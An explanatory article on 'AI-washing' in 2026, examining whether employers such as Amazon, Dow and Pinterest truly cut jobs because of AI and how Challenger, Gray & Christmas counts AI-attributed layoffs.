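# "AI-washing" and the layoffs of early 2026: were the job cuts caused by AI?

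## The accusation of early 2026 and what "AI-washing" means

AI-washing is the practice of blaming artificial intelligence (AI) for a decision that had other main causes. In 2026 the decision was usually a layoff. For years before that, the term mostly meant falsely claiming to use AI. The newer sense spread in January and February 2026, when several large US employers announced job cuts within days of each other and journalists, analysts and economists asked how many of the cuts AI had caused. One critic told Quartz that AI-washing feeds groundless anxiety about the technology and lets executives escape blame for their own mistakes.

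### Four announcements in one week

Four companies announced job cuts in the week of 26 to 30 January 2026. On Tuesday, the image-sharing platform Pinterest said it would lay off less than 15% of its staff, or about 780 people according to PPC Land (2026). The parcel carrier UPS said the same day that it planned to cut up to 30,000 operational jobs during the year. Amazon announced cuts of about 16,000 corporate jobs on Wednesday, and the chemicals maker Dow announced cuts of about 4,500 jobs on Thursday. The Associated Press reported all four together in *Dow to cut about 4,500 jobs as emphasis shifts to AI* (2026).

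Of the four companies, only Pinterest and Dow had cited AI. Pinterest wanted to move resources to "AI-focused roles" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and Dow (2026) planned to reach an earnings target "in part by utilizing AI and automation". Amazon (2026) wrote to employees about layers and bureaucracy and did not mention AI, while UPS was giving up low-profit deliveries for Amazon (CP24, 2026). Amazon and UPS, which were not blaming AI at the time, accounted for about nine in ten of the job cuts in that week's four announcements. Amazon entered the debate mainly because its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had written in June 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce, a connection he later played down.

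Other employers had been citing AI as a reason for job cuts for some months. *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI is the Reason* (Ghosh, 2025) described large firms in several countries becoming more open about it. Lufthansa, the airline, had listed AI among its reasons for planning to cut 4,000 administrative jobs by the end of the decade. One difficulty with statements about such long-term plans is that nobody can yet check whether AI will do the work.

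Reports on AI-washing appeared within days of the January announcements. The New York Times published one by Lora Kelley on 1 February, and the Oman Observer carried it as *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?* (2026). Kelley discussed AI alongside more familiar explanations for layoffs, such as missed financial targets, overhiring, the loss of a big client and tariffs. The next day Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, discussed the layoffs in light of a Yale Budget Lab study that had found no major disruption across the economy. On 8 February The Guardian, in *US Companies Accused of 'AI Washing'* (2026), suggested that tariffs, pandemic overhiring and the pursuit of profit might be larger factors. Zillman (2026), in *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’*, added that Amazon and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML seemed to be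 making ordinary cuts to layers of staff while their businesses grew.

### What the critics alleged

Much of this coverage drew on Forrester, a market research firm that advises companies on technology. In January, Forrester published a forecast of AI's effect on US jobs. The accompanying statement, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, said that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs did not have "mature, vetted AI applications ready to fill those roles". It called this AI washing, which it defined as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation".

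J. P. Gownder, who wrote the forecast with a colleague, explained the basis for the charge in a Forrester blog post, *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*. Every week, clients tell the firm's analysts that their chief executive has announced that AI will replace, say, 20% of the staff, and ask how to do it. When the analysts ask whether the client has a mature AI application ready to do those jobs, nine times out of ten the client has not started on one. In an interview for Visionary Marketing's *AI Job Impact in the US* (2026), Gownder added that building such a system takes 18 to 24 months, "if it works at all", and that the employees' work still needs doing in the meantime.

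The "nine out of ten" figure deserves some caution because it is an analyst's summary of conversations with a skewed sample of clients. A company with a working AI system has less reason to ask Forrester how to build one. In the interview, Gownder applied the figure to all companies announcing AI layoffs, a much broader claim than conversations with clients can support. Gownder called AI the scapegoat "at least today", but did not deny that it would take jobs later. The forecast is that AI and automation will eliminate 6.1% of US jobs, or 10.4 million, by 2030.

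Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton School, made a similar point in the article the Oman Observer carried. Companies were saying they expected to introduce AI that would take over the jobs. "But it hasn't happened yet," Cappelli said, and called this one reason to be skeptical.

Cappelli and Forrester both observe that the AI is not in place, but they draw different conclusions. The lack of a working system refutes a company's claim that AI already does the work. But if a company says only that it expects AI to do the work next year, it would have no working system yet whether or not it was telling the truth, so the observation justifies little more than skepticism. Forrester goes further and holds that the real motive is financial. That claim needs separate evidence, such as falling sales or a savings target that predates any AI plan.

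Other critics offered a motive. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, told Kelley that a layoff made in anticipation of AI sends a "very investor-friendly message", far more so than admitting that the business is struggling. Ben May of the consultancy Oxford Economics suspected that some firms were blaming technological change for layoffs that resulted from past overhiring, CBS News reported in *More companies are pointing to AI as they lay off employees*. Both accounts describe a plausible incentive, but neither establishes that a particular company acted on it.

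### From products to layoffs

In its older sense, AI-washing meant exaggerating the use of AI in marketing. Gartner (2017), another technology research firm, used the term in July 2017 for vendors who were applying the AI label "a little too indiscriminately". By then, more than 1,000 vendors called themselves AI vendors or said they used AI in their products, and Gartner thought the claims were confusing buyers. It compared the practice to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment advisers for misleading statements about their use of AI.

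According to Kelley, the term was then applied more widely. It had mostly been used to call out companies that falsely claimed to use AI, but by early 2026 people also applied it to companies that emphasized AI when explaining layoffs, when the picture might be more complex. Both senses concern overstatement, and a single claim can fit both. For example, a company that says its software replaced 500 dismissed clerks, when it has no such software, misdescribes both its technology and its layoffs. An expert can examine a product to find out whether it contains AI, but checking an explanation for a layoff requires working out what the employer would have done without AI, which can't be determined by inspecting the software.

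Writers in early 2026 disagreed about how broad the newer sense should be. Rogelberg used it to mean falsely attributing layoffs to AI. Zillman included layoffs made in premature anticipation of gains from AI, as well as vague references to AI to justify cuts made for other reasons. By Zillman's definition, a manager who dismisses a team now, sincerely expecting AI to do its work by next year, is AI-washing even if the manager is truthful about the reason. The narrower definition, blaming AI for a cut that had other main causes, seems preferable because it separates bad forecasts from misleading explanations.

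### Replacement, anticipation and funding

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "because of AI", which can describe at least three different situations.

In a replacement cut, the employer lets people go because AI already does their work. Suppose an insurer has run an AI claims system for a year. The system settles more than half of the claims that 200 clerks used to settle by hand, so the insurer dismisses 100 of the clerks. Customers still get their payments as quickly as before. Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* cites the real case of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, where AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) were already displacing workers in finance.

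In an anticipatory cut, managers eliminate jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. For example, a bank might sign a contract for an AI assistant in January and close 300 customer-support posts in February, even though the assistant won't take its first call until the following year. Until then, the remaining staff answer the calls or customers wait. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*, reported from a survey of executives that companies were reducing headcount because of what AI might soon do. Their article came out on 29 January, the day of Dow's announcement.

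A cut to fund AI frees money or posts for AI investment, but AI does not take over the lost work. For example, a software company might stop running events, close its events team and spend the salaries on AI engineers and computing power. The software firm Atlassian gave this kind of reason in March 2026, when it said that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI", according to a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times (2026). Pinterest's talk of reallocating resources also fits here. Kelley reported that most analysts of Amazon saw its cuts in a similar way, as a means of freeing money for data centers.

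The head of the invented software company could truthfully tell the events team that they were losing their jobs because of AI, since they would have stayed without the AI budget. An outsider would be wrong to take this to mean that software now organises events. The bank's explanation likewise describes the managers' thinking accurately but misdescribes what the technology was doing.

News reports mix these meanings. Pinterest had spoken of moving resources to AI roles, but the Associated Press reported that the company was cutting jobs partly because of "increased usage of AI", which sounds much closer to replacement. The Irish Times attributed Oracle's 21,000 job cuts to increased investment in AI. In the same article, a former Oracle strategist who gave only the name Lindsay recalled pressure to use AI at work, and believed that staff had been training "something that [would] ultimately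 replace us". The published reason suggests that Oracle cut jobs to fund AI, while Lindsay's account suggests that AI replaced the staff. Both could be correct, for different jobs or even for the same one.

Some cuts fit none of these descriptions. Chegg, an online education company, eliminated 45% of its workforce in October 2025, citing the "new realities of AI" and reduced traffic from Google. CBS News reasonably listed this among AI-related cuts, but Chegg was describing a loss of visitors, which can happen without the company automating any of its employees' tasks.

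### False, exaggerated and ambiguous explanations

Accusations of AI-washing tend not to distinguish between false, exaggerated and ambiguous claims that AI led to job cuts. A claim is false if AI played no part and the employer would have cut the same jobs at the same time anyway. It is exaggerated if AI played a smaller part than the employer says. It is ambiguous if it doesn't specify whether AI has replaced the workers, may replace them later, or has only taken up money that could have gone to their pay.

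The best way to tell whether a company has falsely blamed AI for layoffs is to find out who does the work afterwards. Gownder told Visionary Marketing that some firms dismiss people in the name of AI and "three weeks later they hire a team in India". If the new team does the same work, AI has not replaced anyone, and it is hard to believe that managers expected it to do so soon. However, Gownder named no companies, so outsiders cannot check his account.

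Rehiring alone is weaker evidence of AI-washing. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shrank its workforce by 40% and promoted a chatbot that it said could do the work of 700 customer service agents. It later resumed recruiting people, after its chief executive conceded that the tools had lowered quality. Klarna seems to differ from the pattern Gownder describes, though Visionary Marketing presents it as an example, because it had a chatbot in use and overestimated it. Forrester's January statement predicts that employers will quietly reverse over half of the layoffs they attribute to AI. Even if they do, many of the reversals could follow from honest misjudgments.

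Exaggeration is harder to detect because one has to estimate what share of the cuts AI caused. That requires knowing which jobs were cut, which tasks AI had taken over and by when, and how employers in the same industry fared without AI. Suppose a company cuts its sales, warehouse and legal departments by 10% each, and its only AI system drafts contracts. AI might explain the legal cuts, but it doesn't explain the others unless the company needed those salaries to pay for the system. News coverage can also exaggerate AI's role after a company announces cuts. Dow used the words "in part" when it cited AI and automation, and the same release mentioned a prolonged trough in its industry. A headline that mentions only AI and automation gives them a larger role than Dow did.

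An ambiguous explanation may contain no false statement. When the owner of the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor cut about 1,300 positions in 2025, its chief executive wrote to employees that "AI is changing the world". This is hard to dispute, but it does not explain why any particular job was cut. The launch date of an AI system would help to show whether it had already replaced workers or the employer only expected it to, and a budget showing where the saved salaries went would reveal whether the cuts were made to fund AI. Employers have these records but seldom publish them.

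### First replies

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was among those who accepted part of the charge in February. He told the broadcaster CNBC-TV18 at a summit in India that there was "some AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs "that they would otherwise do". He said that there was also real displacement of different kinds of jobs, though he did not know the proportions, and he expected its effect to become noticeable in the next few years, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*. His admission carries some weight because OpenAI gains when people believe that AI can replace workers. For the same reason, his claim of real displacement needs support from elsewhere.

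Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, expected notices of AI-related layoffs to keep coming in almost every industry. Most of these reports cited the firm's tally of announced job cuts, which attributed 55,000 to AI in 2025. Challenger told CBS News that companies had invested heavily in AI for years and were now under pressure to show gains, which meant replacing jobs with AI. That pressure could lead companies to actually automate work, or to credit AI with savings that came from elsewhere. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, leaned toward the second explanation in the same report. Simon said that companies wanted to be rid of departments that no longer served them, and that AI was for now "a little bit of a front and an excuse".

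Challenger was right about the notices. By August, employers had attributed 112,000 job cuts in 2026 to AI, according to The Irish Times, and in July AI was the reason they gave most often for the fifth month in a row. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, said in the same article that he had still seen no compelling evidence that these firms were automating much work. Frey and Challenger can both be right, because the tally counts the reasons employers give, which may not be the real ones.

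## How announced job cuts are counted as caused by AI

Most of the figures for AI layoffs in 2026 come from the monthly tally by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm. Employers pay such firms to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Its annual totals of announced job cuts go back to 1989, and it has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. The firm counts the cuts that employers announce and sorts them by the reasons employers give. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) says the result is "not an independent measure of what drove each cut".

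The firm sometimes words employers' explanations as if they were established causes. It wrote in *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) that AI "has been responsible for" 54,836 planned layoffs in 2025, and in the next sentence that employers had cited AI for 71,825 since 2023. Both numbers come from the same tally of employers' explanations. Andy Challenger was more careful a month later in *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026), where he said it was "difficult to say how big an impact AI is having".

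### From an announcement to a number

The firm starts by collecting announcements of job cuts. Its source is mass-layoff data from state labor departments, according to the exchange operator CME Group (2026), which carries a summary of each report. The firm also uses company statements and news articles. In October 2025 it tracked nearly 450 separate plans (*Challenger Report October 2025*, 2025).

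The firm then records how many jobs each employer intends to cut. If the employer gives a range or a plan lasting several years, the firm "records the announced figure". UPS planned to cut up to 30,000 jobs over the whole of 2026, and the firm must have counted all 30,000 in January, because its total for transportation that month was 31,243. An employer that planned to cut 6,000 jobs by 2030 would add 6,000 to a single month's total, even if most of those workers were going to retire by then.

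Finally, the firm files the cut under a reason. Its January table assigns job cuts to 14 reasons, and the 14 figures add up to exactly 108,435, the total for the month. Each job therefore counts once, however many reasons the employer gave. This is a serious limitation, because employers often give several. Dow, for example, had cited AI and automation only "in part", which a table with one reason per job cannot show.

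CME Group lists other limits. The count does not separate cuts due soon from cuts years away, or layoffs from attrition, in which an employer does not replace people who leave. It omits jobs that employers cut in small batches over a long period. It is also not seasonally adjusted, although employers tend to announce many cuts in the first quarter and few in December.

These limits bias the AI figure in different directions. The tally overstates the jobs lost if an employer abandons a plan after the firm has counted it. But a company that stops filling vacancies because software handles the extra work may never announce anything, so the tally misses those jobs. The AI figure also omits employers who automate work and prefer not to mention it. It is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of jobs that AI has eliminated.

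### "Artificial Intelligence" and "Technological Update"

The firm has a second category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", for cuts that may involve AI. According to its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), a cut belongs there when a company says new technology was the main reason and alludes to AI without directly tying it to the cuts. If the company does directly tie AI to the cuts, the firm files them under "Artificial Intelligence".

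In July, the payments company Visa said its 7% job cut was part of an efficiency drive in which it expected AI to change how work was done. The firm counting the job cuts considered this a straightforward case and counted them as caused by AI.

The other case was Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, which eliminated 12 nursing jobs in utilization review, where staff check whether treatment is necessary. It had adopted software from Datavant. The New York State Nurses Association, a union, filed a grievance and said the hospital was replacing people with AI. Hospital leaders called that description misleading. Challenger, Gray & Christmas looked at the union's press release, an article in the local news site Gothamist and Datavant's website, which advertises AI tools. But the hospital had not made clear which Datavant product it was using, so Challenger filed the 12 jobs under "possibly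 AI".

The rule is reasonable for a count of stated reasons, but it produces an odd result here. The AI total includes Visa's cuts but not Montefiore's, because the rule depends on how plainly the employer names AI. Yet Visa was talking about what AI would do, so its reduction looks at least partly like an anticipatory cut. Montefiore's software was already in place, and if it does run on AI, the loss of the nurses' posts is closer to a replacement cut than Visa's reduction is.

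The AI category also includes cuts made to pay for AI. According to CME Group, Andy Challenger said when the firm published its April figures that AI was replacing the money for the roles, whether or not it was replacing the individual jobs. Employers attributed 21,490 cuts to AI that month, but the figure does not show how many of those jobs AI was doing.

The boundary between the categories has made a large difference to the AI count in the past. In its *Challenger Report August 2025* (2025), the firm counted 10,375 cuts explicitly attributed to AI from January through August 2025, and almost twice as many, 20,219, under technological updates "including automation and possibly AI implementation". For August 2024, CME Group (2024) listed 5,943 AI cuts and 9,518 "non-AI technology cuts". If this was the same second category, CME Group described as non-AI a category that the firm later said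 might include AI.

### Where the January 2026 cuts went

The January table gives this breakdown:

| Reason | Announced cuts | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contract loss | 30,784 | 28% |
| Market and economic conditions | 28,392 | 26% |
| Restructuring | 20,044 | 18% |
| Closing of a store, unit or department | 12,738 | 12% |
| Artificial intelligence | 7,624 | 7% |
| Cost-cutting | 3,832 | 4% |
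| All other reasons, including tariffs | 5,021 | 5% |
| Total | 108,435 | 100% |

The table does not name companies, but the category sizes largely show where the biggest cuts were counted. Only contract loss is large enough to include the 30,000 job cuts at UPS, which the firm described as "severing ties with Amazon". "Contract loss" describes these cuts only loosely, since UPS had chosen to give up much of the Amazon work.

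Challenger, Gray & Christmas cannot have counted Amazon's 16,000 cuts under AI, because that category had fewer than 8,000 cuts in total. UPS's cuts made up almost all of the contract loss category, which leaves restructuring and market conditions. Restructuring is more likely, because the firm wrote that Amazon was restructuring its layers of management. Andy Challenger acknowledged that Amazon's chief executive had said AI would eliminate jobs in the coming years, but thought these cuts were due more to overhiring and the removal of layers. So the firm does exercise some judgment, and did not count these cuts under AI just because an executive had made a general prediction about it.

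The firm probably counted Dow's 4,500 cuts under AI, since it wrote that Dow had cited a shift to AI and automation. If so, Dow, a chemicals maker, alone accounted for 59% of the cuts attributed to AI in January. Dow and Pinterest, which cut roughly 780 jobs, would together account for nearly 70%.

A few decisions about how to classify large employers' cuts can therefore determine a month's result. Transport Topics' *Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for Any January Since 2009* reported that Amazon, UPS and Dow accounted for almost half of the January cuts. If the firm had attributed Amazon's cuts to AI, as some press coverage might have suggested, AI's share for January would have been 22% instead of 7%.

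How the firm classified Amazon's previous round, about 14,000 corporate jobs announced in October 2025, is less clear. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the October count included layoffs at Amazon, but the firm did not say which reason it had assigned to them. It could have counted them under cost-cutting, which employers cited for 50,437 jobs that month, AI (31,039), market conditions or closings, but not under restructuring, which totaled only 7,588. The firm appears to have filed Amazon's two rounds, announced three months apart, under different reasons. If it filed the October round under AI, Amazon accounted for about a quarter of the cuts attributed to AI in 2025.

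Critics cited the January table. Scott Dylan, founder of the investment fund NexaTech Ventures, told Quartz that employers had explicitly cited AI for only about 7,600 job cuts, and that the biggest contributors "in actuality" were contract losses, market conditions and restructuring. The low figure shows that few employers blamed AI in January, at least as their main reason. It doesn't show what caused the other 100,000 cuts, because employers supplied those reasons too, and an executive who doesn't want to admit to overhiring can blame market conditions as easily as AI.

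### The count from 2023 to November 2026

Employers attributed 12,742 cuts to AI in 2024 (Eastern Mirror, 2026) and 54,836 in 2025. The firm's total for 2023 through 2025 is 71,825, which leaves 4,247 for 2023. Of the 2025 cuts attributed to AI, 57% were announced in October and only 142 in December.

The monthly figures for 2026 are as follows:

| Month | Announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI share |
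|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | 4,680 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

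The AI figure for March comes from a news item that accompanies Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2025). February's is calculated by subtraction from the running total of 87,714 AI-attributed cuts in the *Challenger Report* for May (2026). By May, employers had cited AI for far more cuts than in all of 2025. May's AI figure was higher than that of any earlier month since Challenger began tracking it, and financial technology companies cited AI for most of their 5,731 cuts that month. The running total reached 101,743 in the *Challenger Report* for June (2026) and 112,713 in July.

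A lull followed. Its size can be worked out from the running totals:

- AI-attributed cuts from January to October: 142,393 − 20,992 = 121,401
- AI-attributed cuts from August to October: 121,401 − 112,713 = 8,688

Employers announced 140,156 job cuts from August through October 2026, of which 8,688, or about 6%, were attributed to AI. August had 3,462 of these and October had 1,265, which leaves 3,961 for September. *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) ranked AI fourth among the reasons for that month's cuts, after five months in first place.

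The November figures for AI appear in Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), which drew on the firm's 3 December report. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN gave the same numbers in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Both outlets gave a total of 214,218 cuts since 2023, which agrees with the earlier series because it is the sum of the 71,825 cuts from 2023 to 2025 and the 142,393 from 2026. The firm's own announcement in *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals for all cuts. In it, Andy Challenger attributes the November increase to economic conditions and to companies "reorganizing around automation and AI". Insurers and makers of consumer products had joined technology companies in citing AI.

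Fortune (2025) described the firm's data as volatile, and the AI series is especially so. AI's share of announced cuts fell from 33% in July to 3% in October, then rose to 28% in November. These swings reflect which large employers happened to announce cuts and what they said about them, rather than changes in the technology. A single month's share is therefore poor evidence of a trend, and the total for the year deserves more weight.

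### AI's share without government cuts

AI's share of all announced cuts rose from 4.7% in the first 11 months of 2025 to 20.6% in the same months of 2026. Part of this increase came from a drop in government cuts, which fell by 92% in 2026. In 2025 the firm had recorded 293,753 cuts from the mass reductions of federal staff and contractors carried out by the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). These raised the total for 2025 and so lowered the share of every other reason, including AI.

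The comparison can also exclude government cuts. The firm counted 308,167 of these in 2025, including 76 in December, which leaves 308,091 for January to November. The firm's *Challenger Report* for November 2025 (2025) reports 54,694 cuts attributed to AI over the same months.

| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Government cuts | 308,091 | 23,794 |
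| All cuts except government | 862,730 | 668,716 |
| AI-attributed cuts | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| AI share of all cuts | 4.7% | 20.6% |
| AI share without government | 6.3% | 21.3% |

This assumes that no government employer cited AI. If a few did, the shares in the last row should be slightly lower.

With government included, AI's share of announced job cuts grew 4.4-fold. The number of AI-attributed cuts grew 2.6-fold, and the fall in total cuts multiplied the share by a further 1.7. Without government, the share grew 3.4-fold, and the fall in total cuts contributed a factor of only 1.3. The federal layoffs of 2025 therefore exaggerate the increase, but most of it remains without them. If the overall total had stayed at its 2025 level, the AI-attributed cuts of 2026 would have made up 12% of it instead of 21%, still well over twice the previous year's share.

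Some of the rest may be due to employers naming AI where they used to speak of new technology. The firm filed 20,219 cuts under "possibly AI" in 2025, all before September. In the first eight months of 2026, it filed only 12 cuts under that category, the nurses at Montefiore, and 1,353 under a separate category for automation. Adding both categories to the AI figures for each year reduces the growth in cuts from 160% to about 90%, unless the two categories grew a lot in the autumn.

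Employers may also have named AI for cuts they would once have blamed on restructuring or the economy. Outside government, cuts that employers attributed to causes other than AI fell by about 282,000, or 35%, while AI-attributed cuts rose by about 88,000. Relabeling can't explain most of that fall, because the fall is more than three times as large as the rise. Retail and warehousing alone announced about 142,000 fewer cuts than in the previous year.

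Relabeling is more likely in technology. From January to October, before the other industries joined in, employers attributed about 73,000 more cuts to AI than in the same months of 2025. Technology companies announced only about 30,000 more cuts of all kinds, though Andy Challenger said in July that they were responsible for most AI-related cutting. Unless well over half of the additional AI-attributed cuts came from other industries, technology companies must have attributed fewer cuts to other causes than they did a year earlier. Either their other problems had eased, or they had begun to attribute cuts with the same causes to AI. The firm's totals don't show which happened, but the companies' own statements sometimes do.

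## What Amazon and Pinterest said about their cuts

Amazon and Pinterest both became part of the AI-washing debate in the last week of January 2026. Pinterest had cited AI in an investor filing, while most of the Amazon executives' comments on AI and jobs were several months old.

### Amazon's forecast of June 2025

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, sent employees a memo about AI agents and generative AI on 17 June 2025. He expected Amazon to need fewer people in some jobs and more in others, according to ITPro's *Andy Jassy memo warns staff that Amazon will "need fewer people"*. Jassy wrote that it was "hard to know exactly where this nets out", but he expected AI to make Amazon efficient enough to "reduce our total corporate workforce" within a few years. Amazon published the memo the same day, according to CBS News's *Amazon CEO says AI agents will soon reduce company's corporate workforce*.

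This was a forecast about the size of the workforce, and Jassy did not announce any layoffs in it. A company can also shrink through attrition.

Two weeks later Jassy went further, saying that AI agents were already handling coding, analytics and research at Amazon (Fortune, 2025). This is the closest he came to describing AI that does employees' work. His claim doesn't establish how many employees Amazon could do without, because an engineer whose agent writes the code may spend the day checking it. Amazon had also cut more than 27,000 jobs in the previous few years, before anyone there credited AI with making layoffs possible.

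### The October cuts and Jassy's denial

On 28 October 2025, Beth Galetti, Amazon's senior vice president in charge of human resources, told employees that the company would eliminate about 14,000 corporate roles, or about 4% of its roughly 350,000 corporate staff. Galetti said the cuts continued work begun the year before to remove layers of management and reduce bureaucracy. She said they would also shift resources to Amazon's "biggest bets", which she did not list.

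Galetti brought up AI further down, to address why a company with strong results was cutting jobs. She called it "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet". It let companies innovate much faster, she wrote, so Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly, with fewer layers and more ownership".

In Galetti's argument, AI is a reason to cut jobs, but it does not do the work of the people who leave. For example, a retailer whose rivals start using AI to change their prices every hour might remove its regional managers so that each store can respond without waiting for approval. AI would contribute to that decision, but it would not do the managers' work. This reasoning does not fit well into any of the three categories of replacement, anticipation and funding. It would come close to funding if the "biggest bets" were mainly AI projects.

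News headlines shortened Galetti's argument. ABC News headlined its story *Amazon to cut at least 14,000 jobs, blames advancement in AI* (2025), and the trade publication CRN used *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says 'AI' Innovation Reason For 'Reducing Roles'*. Both have some basis, since Galetti brought up AI to explain why Amazon was reducing roles, but many readers would have taken them to mean that AI had taken over the jobs.

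Jassy contradicted that reading two days later. On Amazon's quarterly earnings call, he said that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and not really financially driven either, according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He attributed them to culture, saying that Amazon had grown quickly for several years and ended up with more people and more layers. Extra layers, he said, can weaken the "ownership" of the people doing the actual work, who ought to make most of the quick decisions themselves, as quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon's 14,000 layoffs weren't about cutting costs*.

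Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the cuts fell mostly on middle managers, which is some evidence that Amazon was removing layers. Amazon grew from about 798,000 employees at the end of 2019 to 1.55 million by October 2025, but most of them do manual work, so the total is weak evidence of how many layers its offices had added.

Galetti and Jassy differed mainly in emphasis. Jassy also mentioned a "technological transformation" on the call and concluded, as Galetti had, that Amazon had to be lean and flat. It is consistent to say that AI made removing layers urgent but did not cause the layoffs, if Amazon would have had to remove those layers eventually. Jassy's "not right now at least" was also compatible with the June forecast, because he was denying only that AI had driven this round and could still say that it had driven a later one.

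His denial that AI drove the cuts deserves some weight because he was speaking to investors. If Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution is right that investors like to hear of layoffs made in anticipation of AI, an earnings call was the obvious place to attribute them to AI. His denial of a financial motive is harder to believe, since cutting 14,000 corporate jobs saves a lot of money whatever the reason.

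### Did Amazon blame AI for the January cuts?

On 28 January 2026, Galetti wrote to employees again, announcing cuts of roughly 16,000 roles. She gave the same reasons as in October, saying Amazon was "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". Many teams had finalized their changes in October, she wrote, but others "did not complete that work until now". By her account, the two rounds were parts of one reorganization. Together they eliminated about 30,000 jobs, close to 9% of the corporate staff.

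Galetti's January message omitted the passage about AI. In October, she had written that the world was changing quickly and immediately given AI as the example. In January, she wrote of "a world that's changing faster than ever" without giving that example, though a reader who remembered the earlier message could still fill it in. Bloomberg's report, carried by Bloomberg Law as *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026), gave only Galetti's stated reason for the cuts.

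Amazon did not attribute the January cuts to AI when it announced them. Readers linked the cuts to AI because of Jassy's memo from seven months earlier.

They had some grounds for doing so. Jassy had predicted that Amazon's corporate workforce would shrink, and it was shrinking. Galetti had also said in October that in 2026 Amazon expected to keep hiring in important areas, "as Andy talked about earlier this year", while finding more places to remove layers and "realize efficiency gains". In June, Jassy had used the phrase "efficiency gains" for what AI would bring. If Galetti meant the same thing, she was saying that some of the 2026 cuts would come from AI.

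Galetti's phrase "efficiency gains" is weak evidence that Jassy's memo explains the January cuts. It is ordinary business language, and Galetti put it next to the removal of layers. More importantly, a company that expects AI to shrink its workforce over several years can still cut jobs for other reasons in the meantime. The memo would explain the January cuts only if AI had made those jobs unnecessary or managers had chosen them because they expected it to. Nothing in Galetti's message indicates either.

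Although Amazon was the largest employer in the debate, it is a poor example of AI-washing because this announcement did not blame AI. The accusation fits the October message better, but even there Galetti gave AI only as a background reason, and Jassy all but withdrew it within two days. Amazon may also have cut some jobs because AI agents had taken over part of the work, and preferred to talk about bureaucracy instead. Its statements cannot rule this out.

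### Amazon's smaller cuts since January

Galetti had also told employees in January that broad reductions every few months were "not our plan". The layoffs in the second half of 2026 were much smaller, and they make it harder to explain the cuts by a single cause.

In July, Amazon cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence unit but did not confirm how many, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon announces layoffs in artificial general intelligence group* (2026). This is some evidence against the view that Amazon lays people off to pay for AI, though the company may have wanted the money for a different AI project.

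The next month Amazon laid off 121 people in Washington state. Schlosser (2026) reported in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs* that 49 of them worked in one building in Bellevue, in jobs ranging from entry-level software engineer to vice president in the legal department. Entry-level engineers aren't managers, so removing layers of management can't explain all of these cuts.

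Amazon made a larger round of cuts in October, of fewer than 1,000 white-collar jobs in the United States, India and Britain. Most were in the division that runs its main website, according to *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The affected teams included customer service, support for outside sellers and retail engineering, according to *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026). Of all the jobs Amazon cut, these are among the likelier to have been replaced by AI, since other companies use AI to answer customers and Jassy had said that agents were writing code at Amazon. But companies also cut support staff when they move the work abroad or accept slower service, so the choice of teams is weak evidence that AI replaced these workers.

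In November, a notice of 95 Amazon job losses in Washington state became public. Bishop (2026) writes in *Filing* that an Amazon spokesperson confirmed these jobs were part of the retail layoffs already reported. Adding up Amazon's cuts from such notices therefore risks counting the same jobs twice.

The most recent round, on 1 December, affected fewer than 1,000 employees in Kindle, books, human resources and Amazon Business, which sells to companies, according to Betz (2026), in *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*. Brad Glasser, a spokesperson, said that Amazon had "adjusted parts of our teams" because the new structure would help it deliver on its priorities, KIRO 7 reported in *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026). This explanation is even less specific than Galetti's, because it could apply to almost any layoff.

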